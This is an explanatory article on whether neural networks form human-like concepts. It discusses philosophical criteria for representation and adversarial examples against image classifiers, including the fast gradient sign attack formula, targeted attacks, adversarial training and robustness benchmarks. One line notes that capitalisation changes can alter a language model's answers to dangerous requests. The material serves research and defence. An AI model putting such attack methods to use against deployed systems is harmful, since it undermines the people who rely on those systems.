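# Do neural networks form human-like concepts? What adversarial errors and probes can show

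## What would it mean for a neural network to have a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. Neural networks now name the objects in photographs, translate between languages and write computer code. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the networks use concepts like ours to do these things.

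A concept, in the broad sense, is whatever lets a mind or system treat many different things as one kind and reason about them as such. Some researchers infer from the success of neural networks that they have formed concepts. Others point to odd failures. In the best-known case, an image classifier labeled a panda a gibbon after a change to the image too small for people to notice. Part of the disagreement is about what happens inside networks, but much of it arises because people use the word "concept" for different things.

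### From photograph to label

An image classifier is a network that gives each input image a probability for every label on a fixed list. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, the network that made the panda mistake. A photograph enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total.

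The first layer slides 64 small filters across the grid, each a block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large total where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. The next layer does the same kind of arithmetic on these totals, and so on through 22 layers with weights. Towards the end, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. The network averages each of these numbers over all the positions to produce a single list of 1,024 numbers.

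An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Most of the evidence about what a network has learned internally comes from studying these vectors.

GoogLeNet's last layer turns the 1,024 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each label, by taking weighted sums. Dhruv Batra teaches this step with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Multiplying these by the "cat" weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, summing the results and adding a constant of 1.1 gives a cat score of −96.8. With different weights, the same pixels give a "dog" score of 437.9.

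A final operation, softmax, converts the scores to probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "ship" must divide all of its probability among those three even when the picture shows a teapot. A high probability therefore means only that one label scored far higher than the others.

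Language models have the same parts. The input is a sequence of words and word fragments, the layers compute activation vectors for each, and softmax assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might come next.

### Directions

An activation vector of 1,024 numbers specifies a point in a space with 1,024 axes. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the vector. To calculate how far a vector extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. For example, in a layer with just three numbers, one direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a photograph of a dog produces the vector (3, 4, 1), it extends 5 units along that direction. If a teapot produces (1, 0, 5), it extends 0.6 units. If animals in general score high and everything else scores low, the direction could stand for the feature "animal".

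Many researchers suspect that networks store much of what they learn as directions in their activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain that moving a language model's activation vector along a concept's direction should then make the model more likely to express that concept, without affecting unrelated matters. For example, steering from "bird" towards "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the thing is an animal. The hypothesis has exceptions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues showing that some concepts need several dimensions. The months of the year, for example, can lie on a circle.

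To look for a direction, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activation vectors to predict a property, such as whether the input photograph showed an animal.

### What people mean by a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, the parts that make up thoughts. Some philosophers, many influenced by Wittgenstein, take them to be abilities, so having the concept "cat" means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others treat concepts as abstract objects, the meanings that words express. The choice of view affects what would count as evidence about a network. Someone who holds the abilities view will mostly study the network's behavior, while someone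 who holds the representation view will want to examine its internal states.

Psychologists have asked instead what information people use when they sort things. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, traces the answers. The oldest is that people apply definitions, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor", but very few words turned out to have satisfying definitions. Eleanor Rosch proposed prototypes, sets of properties that members of a kind typically have. A penguin has enough of the prototypical properties to count as a bird, though people are slower and less accurate with such atypical members. Other psychologists proposed that people remember a few examples, say a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new things with those. Developmental research then suggested that people also use theories about what makes something a member of a kind. Children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still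 a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat, because they assume that something beneath the surface makes it one. Most psychologists now accept that people use all of these on different occasions.

A classifier that works only from photographs might well match a prototype or a stock of examples. It is harder to see how it could match the judgement about the skunk, since a photograph doesn't show what an animal was born as.

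Gareth Evans set a stricter standard, the generality constraint. In Shea's version, anyone who has the concepts "Anji", "loves" and "Bryce" can think that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual they have a concept of in either place. Sorting alone falls well short of this. Shea points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought. By Evans's standard, GoogLeNet has no concepts, because all it can do with "panda" is give it a probability.

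Newer systems do much better. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator that draws a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square and a language model that writes a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Such combinations are unlikely to have appeared in training. The systems still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or fail on rare combinations, and a change of capital letters can alter a language model's response to a dangerous request. But people also combine ideas imperfectly, and Griffiths and colleagues judge the remaining gap "smaller than ever". Their evidence is mostly about outputs, while Evans's requirement is about the parts of a thought. A fluent sentence about Anji and Bryce does not by itself establish that a model uses the same internal state for "loves"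 in "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji".

### Five claims in one word

Someone who asserts that a network has the concept "animal" could therefore mean at least five things.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the case of "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The network labels ordinary cases correctly | Dogs, sparrows and trout get animal labels; chairs do not |
| Information | An internal state carries the distinction | An activation vector differs in some regular way when the photograph shows an animal |
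| Use | That state drives behaviour | Changing the state changes the network's answers about animals as one would predict |
| Boundary | The category covers the same cases as ours | Corals fall inside it, and a plush dog falls outside |
| Arrangement | The category relates to other concepts as ours does | Birds and fish are kinds of animal, and animals are closer to plants than to chairs |

Any of these can be true while others are false. Imagine a classifier whose training photographs contained many furry animals and hardly any other furry things. It could sort similar new photographs very well by fur texture alone. One of its internal states would carry information about animals, since fur and animals go together in those pictures, and that state would determine the label. The boundary would still be wrong, because the classifier would count a fur coat as an animal but not a trout.

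Real networks have taken such shortcuts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites one that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also notes that a network separating sweaters from shoes might rely on the shape that makes a sweater a sweater, or on other cues people use, such as pleats and laces. It could equally rely on a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or on an accident of the dataset, such as a common background colour. All four strategies may score nearly the same when tested on more photographs from the same collection.

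Information without use is even more common. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although no cognitive system is involved. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but a traveller navigating with it uses only the information about the streets. When a classifier receives a photograph that plainly shows an animal, the raw pixel values already contain the information that an animal is present, before the first layer processes them. Later layers can make that information easier to read off, but they cannot add to it.

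A network's vectors can also have a human-like arrangement without the network meeting the other criteria for having a concept. Nava and Wyart compared the vectors for words such as "organism", "animal", "bird" and "fish" in the language model Gemma 2B with those in word2vec, a much simpler method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Among the patterns of variation that distinguish branches of the hierarchy, the broadest separates animals from plants in both models, and finer ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They proved that this layout follows if words closer together in the hierarchy tend to occur together more often, which they do. A hierarchy in the vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a hierarchy when it answers questions about animals.

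People also get the boundaries of concepts wrong. Shea recounts Tyler Burge's case of a person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, although doctors use the word only for inflammation of the joints. On Burge's account, the person still has the concept "arthritis" but has a false belief about it. If Burge is right, a mismatch at the boundary does not always mean that the concept is missing.

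### When does an internal state represent something?

The claims about information and use concern internal states, and philosophers have a word for a state that stands for something in the world: a representation. In machine learning the word often covers any activation vector whatever. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. Her subject is language models, though she intends the argument for a wide class of networks. She proposes that a pattern of activations, meaning the activation vectors for all the inputs in some task, represents a property if it meets three criteria:

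- *Information*: the pattern "bears information about" the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it should be "possible (at least in principle)" for the activation vector of a single input to misrepresent the property.

She calls them building blocks for a theory of representation and stops short of calling them necessary and sufficient conditions.

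The information that activations h carry about a property Z is the mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the photographs in a task show animals, the initial uncertainty about whether a photograph shows an animal is one bit. If the activations always determine whether it does, no uncertainty remains, and the pattern carries the full bit. Harding speaks of a pattern because a single vector does not vary, and so cannot vary with a property.

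The misrepresentation criterion counts the possibility of error in a state's favour because representations, unlike information, can be false. Information, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines it, is whatever one can learn from an object's causal history, and it is always true. A representation can be false because it is meant to stand for something. When the photograph shows a fur coat, the internal state of the fur-sorting classifier is correct as a fur detector. It is wrong only if its job was to register animals. If one could always redescribe the state as registering whatever triggered it, it could never be wrong about animals, and so it would not represent them. Harding uses the task as the standard. The network was supposed to pick out animals, and on this input the state led it to the wrong answer.

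Harding gives the example of a language model that has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. She distinguishes two situations that would produce this error. The activations might carry no information about parts of speech, in which case there is no representation that could be mistaken. Or they might carry that information in general, but the vector for this sentence has the value for "verb" where it should have the value for "noun". If the second explanation is right, correcting only that value should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares its inputs. It suggests that part of the network can misrepresent two inputs as the same, and that this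 may help explain a wrong label.

So we cannot tell from an error alone whether a system represents animals, since systems with and without such a representation will make mistakes about them.

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion, which says that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. If a map of Toronto gets only the highways right, a driver who keeps to them will do as well as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation does not by itself explain failure. Knowledge is also surely a form of representation, yet nobody can know something false. Yetman instead offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

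Even without the criterion, an adversarial error does not show that a network lacks a concept. Such errors do count for more on Yetman's account than on Harding's, because Yetman's conditions include robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surrounding circumstances, and the panda's label did not survive one. But Yetman leaves open whether the conditions are necessary, so a network that fails one of them may still count as representing pandas on other grounds.

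### Human concepts and others

Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, whereas much of this debate assumes that a network either has our concepts or has none. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He also thinks a concept can be learned to different degrees, as with a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. His test for whether part of a network represents a concept resembles Harding's criteria of information and use. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben doubts that single units pass this test.

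Some of his evidence is that engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only incidental patterns in its first dataset. This shows that the features are general, but not that they are human concepts. For human concepts, he relies on a method by Kim and colleagues, who find a direction in the network's activations for a concept that people have chosen, then measure how moving along it changes the network's predictions. They found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

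As evidence on the other side, he cites adversarial errors, which he argues would be impossible if networks had learned "all and only human concepts". That claim is too strong, because a network could have exactly our concepts and apply them badly, as people sometimes do. The errors support his conclusion only if further evidence shows that the features behind them are real regularities that people do not use.

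Freiesleben also speculates that people probably lack many more concepts useful for prediction than they have. Kim and colleagues' method cannot check this, because a researcher must first supply examples of the concept.

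## Why did an image classifier call a panda a gibbon?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, which the network labeled "panda" with 57.7% probability. They then raised or lowered the photograph's pixel values by a tiny amount. The network labeled the new version "gibbon" with 99.3% probability, although the two photographs look the same to people.

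Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The change to the panda was one step on this scale, or 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. A red value of 143, for example, became 142 or 144. This is the smallest change the image format can record, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything smaller.

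An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and six other researchers, including Goodfellow, had described such examples in an earlier paper. They used an optimisation program to search for a small change that would produce a wrong label. The program reliably found one, and people could not see the change in photographs from ImageNet, the large labeled collection that GoogLeNet's 1,000 labels come from.

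They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training photographs. Random quirks in each network could not easily explain this. Researchers first attributed the errors to the complexity of deep networks, whose output might change so sharply between training examples that every image they classified correctly lay close to one they got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too simple in one respect.

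### Calculating the change

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so it rises as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would change as each weight increased.

Goodfellow and colleagues held the weights fixed and computed the gradient for the photograph instead, which gives one number per colour value. A positive number means that raising that value would increase the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it would.

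Call the cost J, the photograph x, the gradient g and the change to the photograph η. For a small change,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each colour value by at most ε (epsilon). The terms in the sum do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, by adding ε wherever the gradient is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The best change is therefore

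η = ε × sign(g)

and the cost rises by about ε times the sum of the sizes of all the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It replaces the earlier search with a single calculation, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training.

The method ignores the size of each gradient entry. Because the limit applies to each colour value separately, a value that hardly affects the cost changes by as much as one that affects it a great deal. This limit uses the max norm, written ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single value. Limiting the straight-line distance between the two images, written ℓ2, would lead to a different best change. A perturbation budget therefore has to specify both ε and the norm.

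The formula lowers the probability of "panda" without specifying "gibbon" as the replacement. The network's scores for the other labels determine which one ranks highest.

### Why invisible changes add up

The simplest classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. In Dhruv Batra's example of a four-pixel image, the "cat" weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Raising the first, third and fourth pixels by one step and lowering the second by one step increases every term in the sum, so the cat score rises by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8, from −96.8 to −94.0. The dog score was 437.9, so the classifier still doesn't label the image a cat.

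A real photograph has many more terms. If a score is a weighted sum over n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, then changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

ε × m × n

The effect on the score grows with the number of pixel values, even though the limit on the change to each one stays the same.

With the panda's ε of 0.007, GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs and an invented average weight of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, although each input contributes only 0.00007. If one label's score rises by 10.5 and the others stay the same, softmax multiplies that label's probability relative to each of the others by e^10.5, or about 36,000. The real panda example required a smaller shift. "Gibbon" started with a probability of at most 42.3%, because "panda" had 57.7%. To reach 99.3%, the gibbon score had to rise by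 at least 5.3 relative to the panda score.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.007. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and here that root is 388. If every weight is 0.01 in size, the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03. The aligned change has an effect nearly 400 times as large. This is why a classifier can handle the grain in ordinary photographs and still fail on a change that people cannot see.

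GoogLeNet's layers replace negative totals with zero, so its scores are not a single weighted sum of the pixels, and a pixel's effect can change from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues point out, however, that engineers choose such operations because they keep networks close to linear, which makes training easier. When Goodfellow's team altered an image of a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in the direction given by their method, a network's scores changed along conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

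The worked example simplifies the effect of image size. The shift grows in proportion to n only if the average weight stays the same. If networks for larger images have smaller weights, the shift grows more slowly.

### Simple models fail too

If the linear explanation is right, models much simpler than GoogLeNet should also be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far larger change than the panda's, but people can still read the altered digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

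One model was a logistic regression, which tells 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the 784 pixels. The fast gradient sign method is exact for this model because the model is linear. The error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on the altered ones. When the change is displayed as an image, it does not look to people as if it is related to 3s or 7s.

Other models had to choose among all ten digits:

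| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier: one weighted sum per digit | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network: several layers, nearly linear in stretches | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network: responds strongly only near a stored pattern | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF (radial basis function) network was wrong about half the time, but its confidence dropped sharply on the images it got wrong. It is also the least linear of these models, which supports the explanation that linearity causes the errors. However, RBF networks generalise poorly because they respond only to images close to ones they have stored. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks that resisted the attack in a similar way, but could not train them to fit even the training data well.

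Combining networks hardly helped. Twelve maxout networks voting together misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

The linear explanation also accounts for some of the errors that networks share. If different networks learn similar weights from the same task, a change aligned with one network's weights will be roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then showed them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity leaves some of the shared errors unexplained, and other researchers have since proposed different causes for adversarial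 examples.

The logistic regression result shows that deep networks are not especially vulnerable to these attacks, since a model with one weight per pixel fails at least as badly. Goodfellow and colleagues call the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because a network with enough hidden units can in principle compute a function that resists the attacks, while a purely linear model cannot. They still took the errors to suggest that classifiers miss the true concepts behind their labels.

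### Which question the network answered

GoogLeNet's labels are specific ones, such as "indigo bird", "tailed frog", "golden retriever", "container ship" and "garbage truck". "Animal" is not one of them.

The probability the network gave to animals in general is the sum of its probabilities for all the animal labels. For the altered photograph, that sum is at least 99.3%, the probability it gave to "gibbon". For the original, it is at least 57.7%, the probability it gave to "panda", and other animal labels may have made up much of the remaining 42.3%. So in the best-known adversarial error, the network still classified the photograph as showing an animal, but chose the wrong one.

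The label "gibbon" was partly luck, because the attack only pushed the image away from "panda". An attacker could use the same calculation to push the image towards a chosen label, such as "garbage truck". Goodfellow and colleagues tried this kind of targeted attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, starting from images of random noise. One step was enough to produce a "frog" or a "truck" every time. "Airplane" was the hardest class to produce, and one step succeeded 24.7% of the time.

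A network can also label random noise confidently, even when the noise hasn't been altered to fool it. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it gave more than half its probability to a single digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those mistakes. The network had no label for "none of these", but it could have spread its probability evenly over the ten digits.

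### Training on adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method takes little enough computation to run during training, so Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train a maxout network on altered digits as well as the originals, a technique called adversarial training. The network minimized the average of its loss on the original digits and its loss on altered copies with the correct labels. As the weights changed, the researchers kept making new altered copies to fool the current version of the network.

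Adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise did not give the same protection, as the arithmetic above would suggest. A network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still got 86.2% of the adversarial examples wrong. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, lowering a large maxout network's error rate from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

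A network that resists a one-step attack may still fail against a better one. Later researchers therefore trained against projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller gradient steps and pulls the image back within the budget whenever it strays outside. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the general aim as

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

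where θ stands for the weights of the network f, L for the cost, y for the correct label and δ for the change. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the cost of those changes. Because every training step now includes an attack, training can take 3 to 30 times as long as usual.

### How robust are classifiers in 2026?

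Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, when each attack may change an image only by a set amount. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it mainly with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The result is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. One defence on RobustBench scored 71.28% under AutoAttack alone and 64.20% after researchers added adversarial examples made with a related network.

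The table gives results for several budgets, all in the max norm. Colour values are stored on a scale of 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. A budget of 4/255 allows up to four, compared with the one-step change made to the panda image.

| Images and budget | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
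| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard, April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust on the leaderboard, July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

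CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The vision transformers, which use a design borrowed from language models, come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Wu, Song and colleagues trained them mostly on images from an image generator, because transformers need a lot of data. The ImageNet figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones.

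Wang and colleagues had already reached a higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% at 4/255. They enlarged the network to a billion weights and trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, followed by a short stage with full-size images and three-step attacks. Although the network was trained only against max-norm changes, it also beat earlier networks trained that way by about 14 points when attacks were limited by straight-line distance instead.

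The best ImageNet classifiers still label most images correctly when an attacker can change each colour value by up to four times as much as in the panda photograph. The ImageNet classifier in the table gets about 21 images in 100 wrong without any attack, and the attacks add about 17 more. These scores count every wrong label equally, so calling a panda a gibbon lowers robust accuracy as much as calling it a garbage truck.

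Unlike in the MNIST experiment, making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet classifiers scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary classifiers with the same design. The most robust one was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reached 91.0%. Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled, and its newest entries date from 2024.

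A model can score well against changes within a set budget and still be fooled by other changes that people see through. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on plainly visible changes, such as coloured geometric patterns laid over a photograph. Six people choosing among ten labels stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern, while most of the models compared with them often did much worse, starting with the lightest. Across all 36 models, the attack success rate was about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and about 13 points lower for networks ten times as large. Adversarial training on one kind of pattern helped with differently shaped patterns but not with new colours. Resistance to small changes also doesn't guarantee human-like categories, as *Adversarial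 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found for robust ImageNet classifiers.

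## Do adversarial errors come from faults or from real patterns people cannot see?

The linear explanation shows how a tiny change can move a network's scores a long way, but not why training made the network sensitive to that particular change. Training might have left a fault in the weights, or the change might have altered a pattern that helps to tell pandas from gibbons but that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained networks on photographs whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks still classified ordinary photographs well.

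### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. The number might measure how furry the animal is, or something that people have no word for. They consider two classes, with a label y of +1 for one and −1 for the other, and scale each feature f so that it averages zero over all the images and has a variance of one. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label's:

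E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E means the average over all images x with their labels. A useful feature is robust if the match survives the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose every second pixel in photographs of cats is, on average, one step brighter than its neighbours, and in photographs of dogs one step darker. People would not notice, but a network that averaged the difference over thousands of pixels could use it to separate cats from dogs. An attacker could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern by changing each pixel's brightness by a single step.

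In ordinary training, the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels, so fur has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern of pixels. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust classifiers are less accurate on unaltered images because they do not use some of the useful information.

### Learning from wrong labels

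To test whether non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. They then chose a new class for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They labeled each altered photograph with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a bird might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on thousands of these images, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

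They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, where every bird became a "cat" and every deer a "dog". They also ran both versions on a restricted form of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
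| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test photographs were unaltered, so the new network could beat guessing only if it had learned something that is also present in ordinary photographs of cats. If the alterations had merely triggered a fault in the first classifier, they would have contained no such pattern for the new network to learn.

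The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every ordinary bird a cat and get nearly every image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, even though everything people can see in its training images pointed to the wrong answer.

The same idea can explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, networks trained separately will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

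In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

A network that relies on a non-robust feature has an internal state that carries real information about the class, and that state drives its answer. But the network doesn't draw the boundary of the class where people do. If someone alters a photograph of a panda by adding the invisible pattern that goes with gibbons, the network detects that pattern correctly. Its answer is wrong only by our standard, which ignores the pattern.

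### Did the experiment work for another reason?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear classifier using only features he could prove were robust. Trained on the random-label images, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Trained on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the original fixed-rule result is more convincing, even though its accuracy was lower than 63.3%.

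Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered photographs. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test photographs right, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network got 49.7% of the correctly labeled test photographs right. Wallace's explanation is that a trained network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. If it calls a horse on grass a frog, for instance, the next network can learn from that label to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

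Ilyas and colleagues accept that their second network learned from the first in this way. But it could learn only what the first network had learned, and what it learned worked on ordinary photographs. Wallace's result does make it less certain that the alterations carried the information about the classes. The second network's success on the test shows that the labels and images together carried that information, but further evidence is needed to attribute it to the alterations.

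### Adversarial examples that are only faults

Some of that evidence came from a critic. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. He trained eleven CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, each from different random starting weights, and attacked one of them. His attack changed the image to push that classifier towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one.

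The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as a standard attack. But when Nakkiran showed the altered images to a freshly trained network, only 0.8% of them produced the same wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The new network labeled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on standard adversarial examples. It had learned from the visible shapes instead, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, calling birds cats, as in its training labels.

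So these alterations carried almost no information about the classes. The result also helps answer Wallace. A trained network had again given every altered image its wrong label, but the next network did not learn the real classes from those images.

Nakkiran also built a task in which it is hard to see what a non-robust feature could be. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, and became vulnerable because it was forced to memorise the wrong labels.

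Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be faults. They had claimed that removing the faults would still leave some adversarial examples, because some come from useful features.

We can learn very little about a network's concepts from the kind of fault Nakkiran describes. A second network with the same design and training data labels the image correctly, so the error comes from one particular set of weights. The network may recognize pandas by much the same features as people do and still mislabel some images.

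### Telling the two kinds apart

Both kinds of error exist, so it would be useful to know which kind a given error is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a simple difference in how the two kinds respond to ordinary changes to an image. The team altered CIFAR-10 photographs with a standard attack and with Nakkiran's method, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the results. The network had been trained on images changed in the same ways.

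| Altered images | Kept the wrong label | Returned to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring attack | 3.9% | 85.7% |

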